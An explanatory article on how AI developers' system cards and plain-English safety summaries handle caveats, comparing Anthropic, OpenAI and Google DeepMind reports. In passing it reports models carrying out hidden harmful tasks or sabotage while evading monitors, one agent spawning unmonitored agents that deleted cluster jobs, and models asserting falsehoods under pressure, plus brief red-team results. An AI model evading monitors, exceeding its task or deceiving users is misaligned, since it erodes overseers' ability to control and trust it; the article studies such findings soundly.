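# Reporting AI safety findings to the public in plain English without losing the caveats

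## What do AI companies publish about safety, and what is a caveat?

Companies that build large AI models, the trained programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, test each new model before releasing it. They look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and unwanted behaviour, such as lying to users. They publish the results partly by choice and partly because some laws now require it. The main publication is the system card, which some companies call a model card. It is a long technical document released with the model that covers its abilities, safety tests and safeguards. Shorter accounts of the same results also appear, and people outside the field are much more likely to read one of those.

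A caveat is a stated limit on what a finding shows. Suppose a company announces that its model refused 99% of harmful requests, but it tested only requests in English. The English-only testing is a caveat, and someone who plans to use the model in Polish needs to know about it.

### The layers between a test and a headline

A finding starts as raw results: transcripts of the model at work, scores, experts' ratings. Few people outside the company see these. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company behind Claude reports that it ran most of the tests in-house. (Fable and Mythos are one model in two versions. Fable, for the general public, has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos, for vetted users, has looser ones.)

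The system card is the next layer. This one dates from September 2026 and is at least 210 pages long. It mainly suits researchers, officials and the few bloggers who work through every card. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, less often, which cover all of its models at once and argue how large the catastrophic risks from them are. The August 2026 report describes the models as they stood on July 15, and each system card since then explains what the new model changes. Somebody who reads only the card therefore learns what changed in the risk argument without seeing the argument itself.

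The card opens with a four-page executive summary for people who won't read the whole document. The summary is a separate text and can differ from the detailed sections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair of models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, came out on June 9. Its executive summary described the risk from the model acting against its makers' intentions as "low", while the detailed section described it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary 16 days later.

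AI companies write plain-English summaries for readers without technical training. Anthropic (2026) keeps its summaries on a web page called the Transparency Hub. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra consists of seven numbered points and a link to the system card. One of the points reports an unfavorable finding, that the model is less likely than its predecessor to reveal misconduct in its written-out reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read.

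A launch post is mainly for customers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* has three sentences on the company's alignment findings (how far the model behaves as its makers intend), just before comments from early users. News stories come last and reach people who never visit the company's site. In *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Axios gave the price of Fable 5.1 and explained that Mythos 5.1 remains limited to vetted partners. In June, Engadget corrected *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*, which had credited Fable 5 with designing drugs when only Mythos 5 could do so.

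### How a two-page card grew to 200 pages

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues, proposed that developers attach a short document, called a model card, to each model. The card would set out the model's intended uses and how well it worked for different groups of people, for example by age, sex or skin type. The paper included two sample cards, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one for a program that detects toxic comments. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) gives the intended length of a model card as one or two pages.

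Each of those programs performed a single task. In 2022 Nekesha Green and colleagues at Meta argued that a card for one model doesn't show how several models work together in a product, and they proposed system cards to describe the whole system. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, draws the same distinction, but companies have not kept to it. Anthropic uses "system card" for a document about one model, its tests and the decision to release it, and tairc warns in *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* that readers can't tell from the label alone what the document covers.

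These documents have only recently become so long. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), a page for software testers, puts the assessment of Claude 3.5 in June 2024 at 6 pages and the card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 at more than 200. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two months later, passed 300. Some of the added length is justified, because a general-purpose model can write code, give medical advice and run a computer unattended, so it can fail in many more ways than a smile detector can. The September 2026 card has about 50 pages on alignment, 40 on general abilities and 27 on the model's possible welfare.

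A longer model card does not guarantee better coverage, and many cards for smaller models have little detail where caveats belong. Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model records on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to tairc, developers left the evaluation and limitations sections blank more often than most others.

Hardly anyone can keep up with the long documents. Anthropic alone published at least six system cards between June and October 2026. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, posted on the forum LessWrong, a reviewer who routinely reads these cards admitted to skipping parts of that one. Researchers at Berkeley told NTIA that long cards are important but do not serve users or the people AI systems affect. The agency's answer was to publish at several levels of detail, so that members of the public and research specialists can each find a version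 they understand. Short versions are therefore necessary, and someone has to decide what to include in them.

### Evaluations and thresholds

Suppose a company worries that its model could teach burglars to pick locks. It runs an evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. The company writes 100 questions about household locks, gives them to the model and asks a locksmith to mark the answers. Before seeing any results, it also sets a threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. If a model could talk a beginner through opening an ordinary front door, the company will add a filter that blocks questions about lock-picking. The company decides to treat a score of 70 as the sign that a model has reached the threshold, and the model scores 68.

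Reporting only that the model "did not reach the threshold" would leave out important caveats about its score of 68. A second run might give 71, and a stricter locksmith might give 60. The threshold is also about beginners opening doors, while the score is based on written questions, so a person still has to judge what 68 means.

Real thresholds work similarly. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a team would need to develop new ones.

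Anthropic ran three automated tests related to CB-1 on Mythos 5.1. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, both above the 0.80 that the company had set as notable. On a virology quiz with images, it scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. In the third test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and get past the screening done by companies that make DNA to order. It met all the criteria for one virus out of ten, but even the lower level of concern required all ten.

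Two of the three tests supported the same conclusion, and the third did not. In the detailed section, Anthropic concluded that the model's abilities "may cross" CB-1, and added that it is difficult to be fully confident whether any given model does. The company chose to act as if this one had. In the executive summary, Anthropic judged that the model "has" CB-1 capabilities, and covered the uncertainty about both thresholds in a single sentence. The Transparency Hub is further removed from the research, but there Anthropic again mentioned the difficulty of being confident. Evidently, someone decides at each stage whether to include a caveat, so caveats don't disappear steadily as a finding is passed along.

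### Six kinds of caveat

A *scope* caveat concerns what the company did not test. Anthropic used only automated tests to measure what Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, could contribute to biological weapons. It skipped the trials with human experts because the model is not among its most capable. Scope also includes the version of the model, which Engadget got wrong.

*Measurement* caveats are about error in the numbers. An automated attacker made 2,800 attempts to subvert Fable 5.1 while it operated a computer. Two succeeded, compared with five against Claude Opus 5. Anthropic called the difference indistinguishable from noise, and a simple calculation supports this: if both models were equally easy to attack and the attempts were independent, seven successes would split at least as unevenly as five to two about 45% of the time. Graders introduce error too. In one hacking test of Mythos 5.1,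 the model itself judged whether an attack had used the intended flaw.

Errors of this kind matter most close to a threshold. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of the company's own AI progress. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval (a range that shows how far off the estimate could be by chance) of 1.62 to 2.28. The estimate is below the threshold, but the interval extends above it. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2 does not double the pace, and thezvi replied that nobody could say so with confidence. The day after the release, the company announced that it had met the threshold because of the models it expects to build next.

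An *inference* caveat applies when a test stands in for something nobody can safely try. The number may be accurate but still be weak evidence about the danger. Anthropic, for example, increasingly doubts that a good score on the DNA test described above means the designs would work in a living cell, so it plans to drop the test.

*Safeguards* caveats specify whether a result holds with protections on or off. For example, when users shared pictures of themselves, Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes judged their bodies, such as by commenting on whether a waist was slim enough for modelling. Anthropic reduced this with standing instructions on its own site, claude.ai, but a company that builds its own app on the same model does not get those instructions automatically.

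*Confidence* is how sure the authors are of their conclusion. A word that describes risk can also reflect confidence. In August 2026 Anthropic changed its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because, it said, incidents during cybersecurity tests had left it less certain. A reader who sees only the new word could easily think Anthropic had measured an increase in danger.

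*Disclosure* caveats cover what the company withheld. The public version of that August risk report is redacted. Withholding can be justified, since a full account of a weapons test might help someone build a weapon. But tairc argues that the public document should still identify the kind of information withheld, the reason, and who is allowed to see it. Otherwise, people outside the company can't tell whether a result was withheld or the test was never run.

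A single finding can have several kinds of caveat. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run a campaign to manipulate public opinion, and the model scored in the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds. The company had removed the model's safeguards for the test (safeguards). Scores had bunched near the top of the scale, where they no longer distinguish between models (measurement). The targets were simulated people (inference). Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive (confidence). All of this fits into one sentence of the executive summary, so caveats can be brief.

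Sometimes the original report omits a caveat. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced models from developers and outside testers. Eighteen acknowledged limitations, though mostly in general terms. Only 12 stated their assumptions, which include the link between a test and the real world, so inference caveats are probably the most likely to be missing from the original report.

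### Which omissions matter

A four-page summary of a 210-page document leaves out about 98% of it by design. It is better to judge the summary by whether any missing caveat would change the reader's conclusion than by how many caveats are missing.

Whether a writer can drop a caveat depends on the claim it qualifies. In the earlier example of the attacks on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, a writer who says the two models are about equally hard to subvert can leave out the counts and the remark about noise without misleading the reader. But if the writer says Fable 5.1 cut successful attacks by more than half, which is arithmetically correct, the remark about noise has to stay.

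Leaving out a caveat can also frighten people needlessly. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can sometimes carry out sabotage without its monitors noticing, but the evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade them. Without that caveat, readers would picture a model that hides on its own initiative.

What counts as a caveat also depends on the reader. The developer of a fitness app needs to know that Opus 5.5's remarks about bodies are more common outside claude.ai, but someone who just chats with it on claude.ai does not. A summary for the public has to serve both, so its writer must predict what very different readers will conclude from the same paragraph. The writer also usually works for the company that built the model, and Staufer and colleagues point out that developers have a stake in favourable results.

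## How does a company turn a technical report into a plain-English summary?

Anthropic's Transparency Hub is a good place to study this because anyone can compare its summaries with the system cards they condense. Anthropic opened the Hub in February 2025 to show users, policymakers and others how it develops and tests its models, and to meet the growing documentation requirements of different transparency schemes and voluntary commitments in one place (Anthropic, 2025). The Hub is therefore partly for the public and partly for people checking whether Anthropic has met those requirements, which probably explains why every entry starts with a table of release dates, input types and training data.

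Summaries of a few safety tests follow the table, along with conclusions about catastrophic risks in most entries. Anthropic reaches these conclusions under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling such risks. The entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper companion to Claude Opus 5.5, is roughly 1,500 words long.

### Making the text readable

The Sonnet 5.5 entry, from September 2026, is one of the clearest. Anthropic defines technical terms in brackets as they come up. The API, for example, is "the service developers use to build Claude into their own products", and a model's reasoning is the step-by-step thinking it writes out before it acts. But the company doesn't define every term. Near the top, it states that "Autonomy threat model 1 is applicable to Claude Sonnet 5.5" without explaining what that means. It had explained in April, in the entry for Claude Opus 4.7, that the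 phrase refers to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that can act on their own and deceive well enough to make a later catastrophe more likely. Someone who reads only the Sonnet 5.5 entry can't tell whether the sentence is good or bad news.

Each honesty result in the entry ends with the number of the system card section it comes from, so readers can check the paraphrase in a minute or two. But none of the entries from autumn 2026 gives a section number for its conclusion about weapons, the conclusion readers have most reason to check.

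Most results come with a comparison to an earlier model. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the new models, received 61 harmful coding requests ten times each and refused 84.3% of the time, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5. Few people would know what to make of 84.3% alone. The comparison shows progress, but it also draws attention away from the roughly one in six harmful requests that the model went along with. Some scores are useful only for comparing models. Anthropic warns that its ratings of misleading behaviour include test sessions in which the behaviour was unlikely to come up, so a low rating doesn't mean much on its own.

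The company also puts results that got worse in the same bullet point as those that improved, or in the next one, so they are hard to miss. In about 4,100 simulated sessions, Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of eight kinds of misleading behaviour, and Anthropic names the exception, which was dodging sensitive political or social questions. On factual questions, the new model gave more right answers but also slightly more wrong ones. Under pressure to say something it believed was false, it gave in more often than Sonnet 5 did.

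A plain-English summary can be more concrete than the opening pages of the card. In the executive summary of the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic described breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". On the Hub, Anthropic reported that one outside firm, Trajectory Labs, found a way to make a protected model exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, and needed five days to adapt the method to the safeguards used at launch. Anthropic added a one-sentence caveat that the testers had mostly worked on Claude Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, not on Fable 5 itself.

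The Hub's text has lost some of its numbers as it has become plainer. In June 2025, Anthropic summarised a trial in which people tried to plan and acquire a biological weapon. Participants with only basic internet resources scored 25% ± 13%. Those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63% ± 13%, and those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%. Anthropic then restated these results as "about 2.5 times" and "about 1.7 times" better, leaving out the ±, which it had not explained. If the ± marks the range in which the true average plausibly lies, the Sonnet 4 range (31% to 53%) overlaps with the internet-only range (12% to 38%), so the "1.7 times" figure is quite uncertain. In the autumn 2026 entries, Anthropic reports the corresponding tests entirely in words, such as "scored close to Claude Opus 5.5". This is easier to read and avoids false precision, but readers can't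 tell how large the differences were.

### One conclusion in three wordings

In September 2026, Anthropic worded the same weapons conclusion in three different ways. The conclusion concerns CB-1, the lower threshold, which covers helping people with basic technical training make known weapons.

In the entry for Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether any model passes this threshold. It treats Fable 5.1 as having the ability because it had "conservatively treated" earlier, less capable models the same way. With safeguards in place, it considers the remaining catastrophic risk "low but not negligible". The entry is more careful than the executive summary of the matching card, where Anthropic wrote that the model "has" the ability and kept its doubts to one sentence.

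Opus 5.5 came three weeks later. Its description on the Hub left out the sentence about the difficulty of being confident and the estimate of the remaining risk. Only the word "conservatively" still suggested any doubt, and the executive summary of the card omits even that word. In that summary, Anthropic wrote that it treats Opus 5.5 "as having CB-1 capabilities", and explained at more length why the model falls short of the higher threshold for new weapons.

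Anthropic also dropped the word "conservatively" for Sonnet 5.5, writing that it treats the model as able to give this kind of help and deploys it with matching safeguards. It added the useful detail that the model scored close to Opus 5.5 on three automated tests related to the threshold.

There is little sign that the evidence had become firmer, which would have justified dropping the doubt. Across its tests, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1. Sonnet 5.5 was close to Opus 5.5 on the relevant tests and weaker on most others. The doubt in the Fable 5.1 entry was about *any* model, so a new model with similar scores could not have resolved it. The caveat was lost, but perhaps not by the Hub's writers, since it was already missing from the executive summary for Opus 5.5.

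Anthropic seems to have reused a standard Hub paragraph for the Fable 5.1 entry, which may explain why that entry kept its caution. Its cautious sentences are almost identical to those for Claude Opus 5 in July, when Anthropic had also written in the card's executive summary only that it "treats" the model as having the ability. The Sonnet 5.5 entry reads as though somebody wrote it afresh for ordinary readers. "Significant uplift in the construction of non-novel CB weapons" became help to "make known chemical or biological weapons", which is a real improvement, but the new wording left out the doubt. The entry could have kept it in equally plain language, for example "We can't be sure whether Sonnet 5.5 could do this, so we act as if it could."

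Whether the missing caveat matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A reader who asks whether Sonnet 5.5 has filters against weapons requests gets the right answer from any of the three wordings. A reader who asks whether a chatbot could help an amateur make a weapon would conclude from the Fable 5.1 entry that nobody is sure, and from the Sonnet 5.5 entry that it probably could. The omission makes the model look more dangerous than the evidence shows, so the company probably didn't leave the caveat out to look safe.

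The changes in the estimate of the remaining risk are harder to excuse. Anthropic called this risk "very low but not negligible" in its April entry for Opus 4.7, then "low but not negligible" in its entries for Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, from June to early September. It gave no estimate for Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5. Someone who follows the Hub can't tell whether the company meant anything by dropping "very", or whether it still holds the later view.

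The summer's wording was not always cautious, either. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on the June release of Mythos 5, reported that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model to make such weapons. But in the Hub's entry for Fable 5, Anthropic stated without qualification that Mythos 5 has abilities in areas like cybersecurity and biology that "exceed the safety thresholds we set for ourselves". Neither that entry nor the one for Mythos 5 includes a reasoned conclusion about weapons.

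In the Sonnet 5 system card, Anthropic described the model's alignment risk as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". In the Hub entry, Anthropic kept "very low" and left out the rest. The omission makes the model look safer, and it is strange because nearly every other result on the page comes with a comparison to the previous model.

### Which results get a place

A system card covers dozens of tests, but a Hub entry describes only a few. Anthropic calls these "select" and "key" evaluations but gives no rule for choosing them, and the choice changes from model to model.

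| Model | Released (2026) | Tests summarised in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | May | Political even-handedness; attacks through hidden instructions; honesty about unfinished code |
| Sonnet 5 | June | Child safety; mental health; misleading users; elections |
| Opus 5 | July | Child safety; mental health; misleading users; attacks through hidden instructions |
| Fable 5.1 | September | Suicide and self-harm; attacks on computer use; honesty |
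| Mythos 5.1 | September | Turning software flaws into attacks; protein design |
| Opus 5.5 | September | Disordered eating; attempts to leave a closed test environment |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September | Political even-handedness; honesty |
| Haiku 5.5 | October | Elections; harmful tasks and hidden instructions when working as an agent |

A parent who wants to know whether Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5 is better with a teenager who has an eating disorder will find detailed results for Opus 5.5 and none for Sonnet 5.5. The entries for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share no tests, even though the two are one model, and the Mythos 5.1 entry has no conclusions about catastrophic risk. Charts partly make up for this by showing older models' scores on the chosen test. Varying the tests is also reasonable because it lets an entry concentrate on whatever is new or surprising about a model. But a company that picks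 the tests after seeing the results can pick flattering ones, and readers have no way to rule that out.

The Hub doesn't look like simple flattery, since Anthropic's entry for Opus 5.5 includes the remarks about users' bodies and a slightly lower score on requests that could encourage disordered eating. But several unfavourable results about a model are missing from its own entry and appear in another model's. In the card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that the model, working as an agent without extra safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model it evaluated, and helped with legitimate security work more often. The Hub's entry for Opus 5.5 mentions neither result. The refusal rate is in the entry for Haiku 5.5, where Anthropic lists it for comparison. Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of harmful coding requests, compared with 85.2% for Sonnet 5.5 and 88.5% for Mythos 5.1.

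Results from a test of whether a model can carry out a hidden harmful task while doing an assigned job were also split between two entries. The Opus 5.5 entry reports that monitors almost always caught the model when they could read its reasoning. Only the Haiku 5.5 entry reports that, on one test with the reasoning hidden, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time. Anthropic points out that its monitors do read the reasoning in practice, so the reassuring result is the more relevant one. But the 49% figure shows how much depends on being able to read the reasoning, which a reader of the Opus 5.5 entry would want to know. Customers reading about the release were even further from these results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports near the top that the model performed better than any other on the company's broadest alignment test.

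Two earlier entries have similar gaps. In the Fable 5.1 entry, Anthropic reported that the model was "somewhat more honest" than its predecessors in an automated audit. In the card, Anthropic also reported that the model is less honest under pressure than recent models, and more willing to assert things it knows are false when instructed to and when it judges the harm to be low. Both findings can be true because they come from different tests, but Anthropic included only the favourable one in the Hub.

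In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that some responses about suicide and self-harm had got worse, and that new standing instructions on claude.ai had largely fixed the problem. Neither model's entry on the Hub mentions this. The Sonnet 5 entry cites a 96% appropriate response rate for Fable 5, but Anthropic measured that rate on claude.ai with those instructions in place, and a developer building a counselling app would get the model without them.

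Summaries from different dates are also hard to compare because the thresholds change. In the Opus 4.7 entry, Anthropic described CB-2, the higher weapons threshold, in terms of helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources. It later rewrote the definition around replacing world-leading specialists. Anthropic regards this as a clarification and not a change of substance, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. The table of contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold" for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. On the Hub, a model that "does not cross" the threshold in September looks as though it passed the same test as one from April.

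Small mistakes suggest that Anthropic assembles these entries partly by copying and pasting. The Mythos 5.1 entry refers to "UC Santa 50 Barbara". The 50 is a page number from the system card, evidently pasted in with the text. The Sonnet 5 entry attributes its results to "our Claude 4.8 system card", a line that also appears in the Opus 4.8 entry, where it is correct.

Another, more serious leftover is a paragraph about the older Mythos 5 under a coding heading in the Fable 5.1 entry. It is identical to one in Mythos 5's own entry. It refers to "both scenarios", which the Fable 5.1 entry never introduces. These are two simulated campaigns to manipulate public opinion, and the paragraph concludes that the models would need substantial human direction. The September card has a newer, inconclusive result for Mythos 5.1. So the Hub had a reassuring finding from June where readers would look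 for September's, and it was still there on October 2. One person comparing the entry with the card would probably have caught the error.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's seven-point safety overview for GPT-6 Astra is much shorter than a Hub entry, and its system cards have also tended to be shorter than Anthropic's. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi called that model's April 2026 card "stingy" next to Anthropic's "giant doorstops". He thought it told readers relatively little, and he wasn't confident that the tests would have caught a new alignment problem or a new dangerous ability. He did approve of OpenAI building its harmful-content tests around the hardest cases, because the scores still left room to tell good models from better ones. A short card is easier to summarise, but the summary can't include tests that were never run or never written up.

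OpenAI also opened a Safety Evaluations Hub in May 2025. It showed several models' scores on the same few kinds of test, such as refusing harmful requests, resisting attempts to get around the model's rules, and avoiding invented facts. Readers can compare two models more easily this way than with Anthropic's changing selection, but they get less help understanding what a score implies, because the hub has little of the explanation that makes up most of an Anthropic entry.

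Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publishes fairly short model cards. With Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it put the detailed results on dangerous abilities in a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's policy. The model card is short enough for a patient layperson to finish, but much of it assumes that readers know what the tests and thresholds are.

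### The person who wrote OpenAI's reports

Before the public reads a plain-English summary, someone who didn't run the tests has already rewritten the findings at least once, for the system card. David Robinson, who is neither a programmer nor a data scientist, oversaw the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major launches before he resigned in October 2026. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes his team as the channel between the people who build the models and informed outsiders, and remarks that people who do highly technical work usually aren't writers.

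Robinson explained why he left OpenAI in his Atlantic essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. He criticizes how OpenAI makes its models safe, not how it words the results. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as writing that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks is necessary. In a passage thezvi reproduced, he adds that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. In a radio interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said that OpenAI's habit of releasing models and learning from the results had worked well for chatbots. He argued that models that act in the world need the kind of redundancy found at an airport, where one tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a disaster.

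OpenAI replied, according to Mint, that it is working more with outside evaluators, improving its monitoring, and pausing training or holding back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson is one former employee with strong views about OpenAI, but he knew the reports as well as anyone. If he is right about the pace of launches, better writing would not have fixed the reports.

thezvi writes that Robinson was also the lead writer of the system card for Astra, and describes that card as "screaming that things are horribly wrong, for those with ears to hear". thezvi has read a great many system cards and knows which dry sentences should worry him. The public doesn't, so whoever writes the short version has to state the worry outright.

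Robinson was blunter in conversation with the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein. In remarks that thezvi quotes, he said that alignment is a science problem, not an engineering one, and that more money or effort would not solve it because "we don't know how". This caveat applies to every encouraging alignment result that a company publishes. Because it isn't tied to a particular test, a writer who summarises a card one test at a time can easily leave it out.

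## What does a conclusion about one specific risk have to say?

A complete conclusion about one risk has seven parts: the danger and who would cause it, the test, the link from the test to the danger, the threshold, the safeguards in place, the residual risk (what remains with those safeguards working), and how sure the company is. Anthropic spread its findings on Fable 5.1 and known biological weapons over several pages, but all seven parts would fit in a short paragraph like this:

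> Someone with an undergraduate science degree might be able to use this model to make a known biological weapon. The model did worryingly well on two of three automated tests. None of the tests involved work with real microbes, so we can't be sure the model passes our threshold for serious help. We act as if it does and run filters to block requests for help making these weapons. With the filters working, we think the risk of catastrophe is low but not negligible.

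A summary should name the danger so that readers don't have to guess it. A bare number looks like a ranking, and even reporters can misread it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) said that "Threat Model 2" in Anthropic's August risk report covers smaller hazards than Threat Model 1. Anthropic uses that label for AI that automates research and development, where its worst case is progress speeding up at least a thousandfold within a year. In the February edition, Anthropic also used it for new chemical and biological weapons.

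Readers also need to know who or what would cause the harm. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that Anthropic's rating for misalignment covers only harm that a model does on purpose, not sloppy code or honest mistakes. In one incident, an employee's AI agent started other agents that nobody was monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs. If so, the rating doesn't cover the accident, but most people who read that the risk from a misbehaving model is "low" would assume it did.

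### Tying the test to the danger

In summer 2025 a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, complained that companies rarely explain how a published test relates to the risk it is meant to measure. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman made much the same complaint that year. Without that explanation, a reader who learns that a model beat experts on a virology quiz can't tell whether this brings anyone closer to making a weapon.

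*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, is a checklist of 28 items, in six categories, for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, with examples of good reporting. Developers can use it before they publish, and outsiders can use it to grade the published report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the checklist. The reports came out before the checklist existed, so the comparison can't show whether developers follow it. STREAM also can't make a test more relevant, so a test that a company describes fully and honestly could still be poor evidence about weapons.

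Anthropic's August report gives a good example of an explicit link between a test score and a risk, in this case AI that automates research. A test called CoBench asks models to find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, excluding those that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could handle reliably. According to thezvi, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. That figure is a judgement and could be wrong, but publishing it lets readers see how far away the company thinks the danger is and argue with the estimate.

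The conclusion also has to say where the threshold is, because "does not reach the threshold" means little without that. Anthropic reworded CB-2, its threshold for new weapons, so that a model reaches it only if it can replace scarce experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may significantly help the relevant groups without reaching CB-2. Someone who reads only that a model "does not cross CB-2" would probably conclude that it is of little use to a weapons team.

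Crossing a threshold can also sound worse than it is. Anthropic describes its threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a possible early warning, and says crossing it would not show that the danger had arrived.

### "Can", "cannot rule out" and "treat as"

A developer that says "we found that the model can break into a bank's network" is reporting something that happened in a test, whereas "we could not rule out that it can" means that the tests did not settle the question. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A reporter who wrote that Astra *had* those capabilities would have claimed more than OpenAI did.

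How much "cannot rule out" should worry a reader depends on how hard the company tried to rule the danger out, since a company that ran no tests could say the same. The phrase is a warning about the model if the model nearly passed a demanding test, but it mostly reflects the limits of the test if the test was too easy to tell strong models apart. A summary therefore has to explain why the company couldn't rule the danger out, which usually takes one more clause.

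Companies often have to act before they know whether a model poses a particular risk. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used before. These included filters against requests for help with biological weapons and tighter security around the model's weights, the files that contain the trained model. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold that called for these protections. It had ruled this out for earlier models but could not do so for Opus 4. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day under the older ASL-2 standard.

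The ASL-3 label therefore recorded a decision about Opus 4, not a measurement. Similarly, a school can be right to evacuate because of a smell of gas before anyone has measured a leak, even if there turns out to be none.

Problems start when people later treat the precaution as evidence. Anthropic's CB-1 decision for Fable 5.1 rested partly on its earlier decisions about weaker models, and by October 2026 Anthropic was also treating the small Haiku 5.5 "as meeting our CB-1 threshold". Each step is cautious and sensible, but the last decision can look like a test result to someone who hasn't read the earlier ones. The reasoning behind these decisions also matters more than it used to. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's 2026 policy puts less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

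### Ability without safeguards and risk with them

Companies often test a model with its safeguards switched off to find out the worst it could do. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but the risk from each depends on its filters and on who can use it. A reader who thinks the results of a test without safeguards describe the public product will overestimate the danger.

Safeguards are not always on, though it is just as easy to assume they are. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the outside workers who give feedback on its models. The Next Web reports that this involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have caught.

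Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the old conversations, which flagged 1,197, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world danger, but it sees an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

It also revised its February rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". Readers of the original rating were relying on filters that were off for thousands of people. The correction may also be why the word "very" disappeared from the weapons conclusions on the Transparency Hub between April and June, a change for which the Hub gives no reason.

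Anthropic intends its ASL-3 security protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies from stealing a model. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable government hackers, according to a security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The filters would not work against a thief who had a copy of the weights, so a rating that assumes they work also assumes that nobody has stolen the model.

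### When one model inherits another's conclusion

Anthropic reasoned that Sonnet 5.5 is less capable than Opus 5.5 on most of its tests, and that Opus 5.5 does not reach the higher thresholds for weapons or autonomy, so Sonnet 5.5 doesn't either. This reasoning saves a lot of testing and is often right, but a model that is weaker on most tests may still be stronger at the particular skill that makes one risk serious.

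The inference works for dangers that depend on ability, as long as the newer model is weaker in every ability the danger requires, not just weaker on average. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that AI progress can be "jagged", with a model improving quickly at tasks like coding while remaining unreliable at others. On Anthropic's capability index, which combines many tests into one number, Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 and Opus 5.5 scored 169.12. That 1.19-point gap is slightly smaller than the gap of about 1.5 points between Mythos 5 and Model 2, which came with wide error bars, so the index alone is weak evidence that Sonnet 5.5 is the less capable model.

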